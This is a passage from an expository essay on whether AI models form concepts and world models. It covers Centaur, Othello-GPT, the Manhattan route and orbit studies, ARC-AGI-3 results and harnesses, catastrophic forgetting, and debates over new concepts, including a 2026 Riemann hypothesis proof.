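In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset of over ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, all written out as text. They trained the model to predict only people's choices, not the rest of the text.

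For people who were not in the training data, Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. The loss was 0.58 (about 56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 (about 57%) for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well when the experiments changed. In one Psych-101 task, people choose spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships, Centaur predicted people's choices better than a specialised model, with a loss of 0.51 compared with 0.61. It also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

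Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, which *National Science Open* first published online in December 2025, tested whether this success depended on the instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and altered the text in three ways:

- **No instructions.** They kept only the description of what happened on each turn, such as which tree the person saw and how many points they got for planting it.
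- **No context.** They removed this description too, and left only the sequence of keys the person had pressed.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the real instructions with a command to output J at every choice, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur's predictions got significantly worse in every case, so it had been making some use of the missing information. But without instructions, or with misleading ones, it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than the original Llama on two. Given only the sequence of keys, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

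The test with misleading instructions is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, and the text showed a person who kept pressing other keys despite the command. Even someone who understood the command might predict that this person would keep ignoring it. Removing the instructions is not decisive either, because the description of each turn can reveal much of the task.

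The sequence of keys avoids both problems because it contains no information about the task. Centaur's success with it shows that a model can outperform a specialised one using only people's past choices. Xie and Zhu report a similar result in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They also report that, without the history of choices, Centaur does worse than specialised models on some other tasks. These findings are strong evidence that a model can fit people's choices well without understanding the experiment, but they are not strong evidence that Centaur understands nothing about it.

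In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave information about how the spaceship task works to language models that lacked Centaur's training. In some comparisons, these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The paper argues that matching people's behaviour is not evidence of thinking as people do.

Centaur's creators had made some concessions before these criticisms appeared. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), they first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then tempered this claim in *Nature*. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind. Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's results for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they had not responded by the time of publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told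 Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the whole approach, but enough to shift the burden of proof. Liu and Ding also say that their results do not invalidate the general approach.

None of this carries over to language models in general. Centaur went through a long period of training that rewarded only predicting choices, so any pattern in the choices was worth learning. Developers train ordinary chat models to follow instructions, so telling one to output J at every choice would test something quite different.

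### Whether reasoning models do better

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models have smaller gaps, as might be expected since they can recall the definition and check their work before they answer. In the 2025 study, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest potemkin rate of the seven models for classification but tied for the highest in editing. Its editing rate of 0.52 was clearly worse than the 0.36 of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that does not reason before it answers.

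Reasoning models were more consistent with their own examples than GPT-4o was. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 for inconsistency and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, while GPT-4o scored 0.64. But when the models had to write, answer and mark their own questions, the doubled error rate was 0.66 for o3-mini and 0.50 for R1, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o.

The 2026 study does not show steady progress either. Averaged over the six tests on examples and properties, GPT-5 scored 0.83, GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.78. GPT-4o came close to the maximum on several of these tests, although it had often contradicted itself in 2025. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, which evidently affect scores a great deal, so comparing their scores is a poor way to judge whether models have improved.

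The 2026 study also did not ask models to define concepts before using them, and it included none of the leading models of late 2026. It is therefore still unclear whether the gap between defining a concept and using it has narrowed.

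## Learning how a domain works

Many concepts are useful because they are part of an explanation of how things work. The concept of gravity, for example, lets people predict the paths of undiscovered planets. A world model is an internal model of how a domain works that supports predictions in new situations. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained only to predict what comes next acquire one.

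### Curves and laws

Suppose an astronomer records Earth's position every week for a few years and fits a curve to the results. The curve will predict next year's positions very well, because Earth follows almost the same path every year. But it is no help with a planet four times as far from the sun. Newton's law of gravity covers both:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For circular orbits, the law implies that the length of a year is proportional to r^(3/2), so the distant planet takes 4^(3/2) = 8 years to orbit the sun. The law also covers situations that don't exist. If the sun were four times as heavy and Earth stayed at the same distance, a year would last six months.

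More measurements of Earth would not show whether someone was using the curve or the law. Constantin similarly doubted that the Breakout agent knew the law of reflection. To settle such doubts, researchers can look for a model of the domain inside the network or give the network a task on which a curve would fail.

### An Othello board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To work out which moves are legal, a player needs to know the colour of every disc.

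Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. The records listed only the squares on which players had placed discs, and did not indicate that there was a board or that the discs had colours. Before training, the model's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time. This error rate fell to 0.01% for a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and to 5.17% for one trained on about 112,000 championship games.

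The model could not have done this by memorising games. When the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the state of the board in the model's internal activity. A two-layer probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. A simpler probe, which used only weighted sums, had an error rate of at least 20%. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

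A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that simple probes work well if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a simple probe for "black" would have to reverse direction after every move. The model represented the board simply, but in different categories from those the researchers first tried.

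To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues changed the model's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the change. On 1,000 boards that can't occur in a real game, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change. No training game could have included those boards, so the model must have been working out the legal moves from its internal board.

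According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), models with few layers do not use their representation of the board to choose moves.

### Possible and impossible events

Othello has a few exact rules, unlike the world that people write about. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that ordinary language models represent what can happen in the real world. It uses sentences describing events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday).

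The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in this respect and recorded a model's activity at the final full stop. For each two categories, they averaged the differences to get a direction:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ and r₋ are the activity for the two sentences in a pair. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activity lay further along v.

In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions also worked on other kinds of sentences. The impossible events used to find them broke laws of physics, but the directions picked out biological impossibilities too, such as someone being born with two wings. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy for even the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible, where guessing would give 50%.

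The directions also reflected disagreement between people. The researchers fitted a formula that uses a sentence's position along three of the directions to predict how people will classify it, then tested the formula on sentences they had left out of the fitting. The table compares the formula's predictions using Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with predictions based on the probability the model assigned to each sentence.

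| Someone is about to… | People who called it possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

There is some evidence that the models use these directions. When the researchers added the direction for "impossible" to a smaller Gemma model, it suggested measuring furniture with a telescope or a microscope instead of a tape measure. It also suggested a laser, which would work. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

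The study shows that models represent the difference between possible and impossible events, but it shows much less about whether they represent what makes an event impossible. A model could learn that fire does not cool drinks as a separate fact, without any general idea of heat. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing the directions on sentences that break physical laws in different ways, which would help show what the models have learned about those laws.

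### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north, east, east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks.

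By the usual measures, the networks had learned the map. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe could identify the current intersection from that network's activity 91% of the time.

But a network can predict legal turns without tracking the current location, because many intersections allow the same turns. So the researchers used two stricter tests. Both can be illustrated with a driver who starts in the south-west corner of a town with four rows of four intersections.

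- **Sequence compression.** "East, north" and "north, east" lead to the same intersection, so a network that knows the map should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Sequence distinction.** "East, north" and "east, east, north" lead to neighbouring intersections. All four directions are legal from both, but only from the first can the driver go east twice without leaving town. A network that knows the map should allow "east, east" after the first route and not after the second.

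Distinction has two scores. One is the share of the differences a network finds that are real, and the other is the share of the real differences that it finds. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training routes | Compression | Differences that are real | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

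The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations of one route, and the network failed if it gave any turn in any of them a probability below 1% after the other route. Since 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5, the random-walk network could have scored 0.50 even if nearly 98% of continuations passed. With a cut-off of 0.01%, its score rose to 0.79 and its distinction score was still almost perfect, but the shortest-route network scored only 0.36 on compression.

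The researchers also drew a street map from the random-walk network's routes. It had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors alone could not explain the network's map.

Detours showed why this matters. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly

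0.99³⁸ ≈ 68%

of trips would have had no detour at all. This suggests that the network rarely recovered from even one. With a 10% chance, only 8% of its routes were valid. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network learns next. Any learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the same examples. A network with a model of a domain should prefer rules that depend on the true state of that domain. For Othello, their inductive bias probe works like this:

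1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 examples, each a list of moves with the label of the resulting board.
3. Check whether it gives the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and whether its labels for different boards vary independently.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

In their main experiment, they trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, so it had learned more than a curve for one planet. But after fine-tuning on small new tasks, it often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar states.

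The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

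That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Nobody could work out the force on the planet from its path alone. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the network two correct forces from each solar system in the test. In a separate test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the masses did not matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also got a wrong law when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the masses can be worked out from the bodies' movements.

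A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), argues that the failure came from how the network was set up. The original network divided space into thousands of strips and began with no information about which strips were next to each other. The reply reports that a few general changes, such as making nearby positions similar from the start, are enough for a network to learn the right model. Which model it learns depends on how much of the path it can see. With a long stretch, it learns Kepler's ellipses. With only a few recent positions, it learns something like Newton's account, in which

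x_next ≈ 2x_now − x_before + a·(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between observations. A network that can see the whole orbit doesn't need to know a, because it can fit an ellipse instead. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee Newton's law, but not that networks are unable to learn it.

### Why the results differ

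One reason is the training data. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two Othello networks from 2022. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the first network completed 97% of games legally and the second completed 5%. Good players avoid bad positions, so championship games contain little information about what is legal after a blunder.

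The random games were also far more numerous, but variety seems to matter more than quantity, as it did when Li and Webb trained networks on A-B-A patterns. The Manhattan network that learned from routes with traffic had ten times as many examples as the shortest-route network and was about 17 times as large, yet it did no better on compression.

The studies also use different standards. Working out legal moves requires some knowledge of the board, but not always all of it. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had been trained on a million Othello games and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board were often still the same as those on the real board. The 2022 result is compatible with this, because a probe that gets each of 64 squares right 98.3% of the time would get the whole board right only about a third of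 the time if its errors were independent.

On the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello was no more likely than an untrained one to give the same label to the same board. But when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, it got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for an untrained network. So it had learned something useful about the board, even though it did not base its answers to new tasks on the board by default.

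The orbit and taxi networks were trained only on coordinates or directions, whereas Newton also knew how things fall on Earth. Large language models are trained on text about both orbits and falling objects, so they might be expected to do better. In a small test, the 2025 study gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force, and most of the answers were poor.

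The problem is simple to solve. Multiplying each known outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives almost the same number, 0.02118 and 0.02119 for the first two in the researchers' example. Dividing that number by the square of any other distance gives the missing outcome. All three models could surely have stated the inverse-square law, so this looks like another case of knowing a rule but failing to use it. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

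### Physics in generated video

Video models learn from recordings, which show much more of the physical world than lists of moves or coordinates do. But a realistic video is weak evidence of a world model, because a model can generate a convincing clip of a glass falling off a table if its training data included many falling glasses. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) draws this distinction in its title.

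A better test is to change one thing, such as putting a cushion where the glass will land, and see whether the rest of the video changes as it should. *CRONOS* (2026) is a benchmark for this counterfactual consistency, while *PhyGround* (2026) tests physical reasoning more broadly. Counterfactual tests are especially useful because they can identify systems like PhysNet, which was good at one kind of prediction but could make no other.

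## Learning and forming new concepts after training

A world model learned in training is of little use in a world with different rules. Someone who watches strangers play an unfamiliar board game may work out the rules, may remember them a week later, and might even notice a tactic the players have no word for. These are separate abilities: working something out during a task, retaining what was learned, and forming a concept that nobody had before. AI systems improved greatly at the first during 2026, but there is much less evidence of progress on the other two.

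### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 simple computer games that test the first ability. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the aim is. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

In one game, players have to reproduce the picture in the top left corner, using one key to rotate a container and another to pour paint. They can learn what the keys do in a few moves, but it is harder to realise that the picture is a target and that the container has to point the right way before they pour.

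Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If a typical person who finishes a level takes h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose a model finishes only the first three levels, and takes 10, 20 and 40 actions where a person takes 10 each time. Its score for the game is

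(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%

The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person could finish them all.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50% under the Foundation's later, revised scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original figures, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 0.37%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 1/15, or 6.7%, so even the introductory levels were mostly too hard for the models.

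ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs to find out why these two slightly newer models scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that, in the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified which key rotated the container by its fourth move and which key poured the paint by its sixth, but never combined the two.

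Familiar concepts also caused mistakes. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout because it saw what looked like bricks and a paddle, and it wasted its moves as a result. In the terms of Tenenbaum's number game, the model assigned too high a prior to games it already knew.

### Scores from March to December

These failures did not last long. The table shows scores on the semi-private set of 55 games that the Foundation uses to test commercial models. Each column is for a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

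| Model | Results from | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the Foundation's annual results. The March score comes from a similarly minimal setup, which the Foundation did not call a harness at the time.

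A harness gives the model the current state of the game, requests a move and passes it to the game. It also controls how much of the model's earlier work is included in each new input. A language model has no memory between requests, so if it works out on turn 10 that a key rotates the container, it can use that information on turn 11 only if the harness includes it in the input.

The standard harness keeps the notes the model chooses to write down but discards the hidden reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning, and it condenses conversations that outgrow the model's context window, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used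 the same setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

The adapter made far more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". If "none" switches off hidden reasoning, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the benefit must have come from keeping the rest of the conversation.

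This suggests that Astra could already work out most of the games but often lost track of what it had learned when using the standard harness. The standard score is still better for comparing different companies' models. But people can remember their reasoning from one move to the next without writing it down, so the adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played.

Other harnesses do much more than preserve memory. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0% with or without it. Its designers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but this is the developer's own figure. High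 scores on the public games also mean little, since a program can get 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### Comparing Astra with people

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, so Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player. ARC Prize found that once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually won.

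This is a big change from the game-playing networks that Constantin and Lake discussed, which needed hundreds of hours of practice to master one game. But Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw its first game.

Astra's notes also look more like concepts than reflexes. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, then others to fight guards and to predict where patrols would move. It also checked its predictions against what happened, which a system with only a list of good moves would not need to do.

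People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. The efficiency score does not reflect this difference because it counts actions, not computation.

Another worry is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It notes that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual colour for each digit, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. It also compares each new game with older ones by checking whether a single program could solve both games and be much shorter than two separate programs. But a developer could still generate thousands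 of its own instruction-free games and train on those.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra would have practised working out unfamiliar games. That is different from memorising answers, but it would make the result less general than it looks. The same issue applies to the networks that learned new meanings for "jump".

ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Pressing the same key in the same situation always gives the same result, so a player can learn what a key does from one observation. Someone learning to manage a team or treat an illness can't rely on one observation, because the same action can have different results.

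### Why models forget

The games test memory only within a single game, which takes a person about 20 minutes at most. Later levels build on earlier ones, so a player has to remember what the keys do, but doesn't have to remember anything until the next day.

Developers keep a language model's weights fixed after training partly because many people use the same model, and the developer would have to test it again after every change. Changing the weights can also destroy what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

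A network with just two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the network has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it leaves w₂ alone and raises w₁ to 3. The new answer is right. But the old input now gives 3 + 1 = 4, although nobody told the network that the old answer was wrong.

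The network could have fit both examples with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which give 2 for the old input and 3 for the new one. Training did not find these weights because it no longer included the old example. One remedy is to keep mixing old examples with new ones, but this takes a lot of computation when the old examples are a large part of the internet. Another is to change only a small part of the network, which reduces forgetting but can also limit how much the network learns.

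Developers update their models in large batches. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A new version may know more than the last one, but replacing a model is quite different from having a single model get better at a job as it does it.

### Substitutes for learning

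The simplest substitute for changing the weights is to keep everything in the model's input. This works well until the input gets too long or too expensive to process. Compaction, which replaces earlier input with a summary, delays that point, but the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

Information kept in notes or retrieval systems can last indefinitely. Retrieval systems store information outside the model and search for the relevant parts when needed. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 ARC Prize for papers with a form of retrieval, according to Faisal. Their system keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done, which the model searches by writing code. In some ways this is better than human memory, since the record is exact and never fades.

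Written notes may not be able to replace learning that changes how someone thinks. A chess beginner can look up the rule for castling in a notebook, but even a very good notebook won't give them a master's sense of which positions are dangerous, which the master often couldn't write down. Similarly, a model with notes has to interpret them using the concepts already in its weights, and it can only look up a note if something prompts it to.

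This objection is stronger for skills than for facts and rules. Astra's notes on a game were evidently enough for it to play the game well. A model deployed at a company could probably learn most of the company's procedures from documents, but might struggle to develop the judgement an employee has after a year in the job.

A different approach is to change the weights for one task at a time. ARC competitors do this through test-time training, in which they train a network further on each puzzle's demonstrations. The Foundation calls this method the breakthrough of its 2024 competition, and the 2025 winners used it too. In 2026 the best score on the competition's private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24% to 91%, which Faisal attributes to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. So there is good evidence that weights can usefully change after the main training.

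But these systems don't have to keep what they learn. A program can return to its original weights before each puzzle, discarding what it learned from the last one, so it doesn't have to prevent new learning from overwriting old. Continual learning in the full sense would mean learning one thing after another in the same weights without losing the earlier ones, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the puzzle competitions test for it.

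### The dispute over new concepts

Even a system that kept everything it learned might learn only concepts that people already had. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, thinks language models lack most of what people use to create new concepts. In an online discussion, he said he wanted to see a model understand an idea well enough to find new instances of it, reshape it when given new constraints, and notice which evidence matters to it. He said he would not be impressed by a model that made an analogy or drew a valid inference.

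He also set a minimum standard for what counts as a new concept. A model might learn from examples to pick out things that are red and smaller than a microwave, but that only joins two concepts it already has. Novelty alone is not enough either. A short program could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space where every subset with property P also has property Q". Some would be new and a few might be useful, but the program could not identify the useful ones.

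His example of a real new concept was angular momentum. For an object moving around a point, it is

L = r × p

where r is the object's position relative to the point and p is its momentum, or mass times velocity. When the object moves at right angles to the line joining it to the point, the size of L is just mass times distance times speed. If a comet passes the sun at 40 km/s at its closest and is four times as far away at its most distant, it will be moving at 10 km/s there, because L stays the same. The same idea explains why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms. Someone who has the concept can see that these are the same problem.

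Benson-Tilsen suggested training a model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, then giving it some examples and checking whether it could answer questions about the concept. One commenter expected a good reasoning model to notice that r × p kept turning up in different problems. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would not surprise him much, and concluded that his test was badly specified. Important concepts tend to develop gradually out of many earlier ones, and people had worked on angular momentum long before anyone defined the operation ×, so it was unclear whether to remove × from the text too.

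Creating concepts is hard to separate from combining them. Angular momentum, for example, is a combination of position and momentum. Another commenter argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that clever people have better building blocks and search through the combinations more efficiently. On that view, models already have the basic tools and mainly need to get better at noticing when their thinking is going nowhere and at sticking to long projects. Benson-Tilsen replied that differences between clever and ordinary people reveal little about what intelligence requires, because nearly all children have the important part, which they use to build their whole picture of the world.

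Another reply was that people are also slow to learn and form new concepts. They may need weeks or months to absorb a new way of thinking, and important new concepts are rare and spread slowly. An AI system that used existing concepts well could therefore become very capable without inventing any. This is a good argument about what AI might be able to do, but it does not contradict Benson-Tilsen's claim that AI systems lack the ability to invent concepts. He also denied that models used their existing concepts well, and said he saw concept creation as a sign of powerful AI, not necessarily an obstacle to it.

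The two sides seem to have different kinds of novelty in mind. Nearly every child comes to understand that objects still exist when hidden, a concept that is new to the child. Very few people ever create a concept that is new to the world. Astra's models of unfamiliar games are evidence of the first kind, though the models may be built entirely from familiar parts. A reasonable test for the second kind is whether people or other systems go on to use the new combination as a single idea in problems other than the one it came from, as they do with angular momentum but not with "red and smaller than a microwave".

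### The Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical result announced in 2026 is a useful test case. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which predicts in effect that prime numbers are spread out as evenly as they can be. He published the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument.

Two independent groups said the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Mint's *Who is Levent Alpöge?* identifies the checkers as the Lean and Mathlib communities. Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement it contains. People still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption.

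Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the idea to a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. He proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The two have a lot in common. For example, x² − 1 factors into (x − 1)(x + 1), much as 15 factors into 3 × 5. But Stepanov's proof used a technique from calculus, which works on polynomials but not on whole numbers. The derivative of x² is 2x, but 15 doesn't have a useful derivative in this sense.

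Alpöge says that he found a substitute for calculus, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested the square root of a quantity X in the argument. On this account, the step most like a new concept was Alpöge's substitute, though even that was a new use for transformations that mathematicians already knew.

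But Claude did much more than choose a length. Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me" near the end, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. Those parts could contain useful new concepts that nobody has recognised. The proof's length is weak evidence against this, since good concepts usually make arguments shorter and this one has 17 million lines of code. A draft in ordinary mathematical language was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge plans to write a proper version, which should make it easier to tell whether the proof contains such concepts. If the readable proof depends on definitions that came from Claude, and other mathematicians start using them elsewhere, Benson-Tilsen's view will look much less plausible.

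The result does show that people can underestimate how much a human and a model can do together. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that humans and AI might be able to solve the problem by 2050.

### Other discoveries of 2026

Many other results are limited as evidence about concepts for the same reason. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that if removing any one line from a network of points and lines never cuts off part of the network, one can choose a collection of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. People had already defined the networks, the loops and the question. They had also defined the problems that Paul Erdős left behind, some of which AI systems have helped to solve. Solving such a problem may require a new concept, but the correctness of a proof does not show that it used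 one.

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, though OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. Benson-Tilsen has said he now finds it plausible that models will form some concepts in a limited way, but that he would still be surprised if they produced large numbers as interesting and useful as people's. The number of manuscripts is impressive evidence of productivity, but it doesn't establish whether the model formed such concepts. It will take time to find out whether mathematicians adopt any of its definitions.

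Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system. This is weaker evidence, because it is unclear how much Claude contributed. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Even if Claude had found the system alone, discovering a new enzyme is different from creating a new concept. Biologists already know what an enzyme is, and can usually describe a new one in familiar terms.

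The ARC Prize Foundation also distinguishes these achievements from invention. Faisal reports that the foundation sees the year's results, including the Riemann proof, as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will include tasks that require new ideas. These tasks may be difficult to score, because designers can choose a game's winning position in advance but can't specify a new concept without already having it.

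## Whether having concepts amounts to general understanding

Two people can agree that a language model has a good concept of "France" and an unreliable one of "third cousin", and still disagree about whether it has general understanding. They may differ over how many domains a system has to handle, or over whether understanding requires anything beyond handling them well. Most of the published debate is about general intelligence, but many objections to calling a machine intelligent are doubts about whether it understands anything.

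### The argument from breadth and depth

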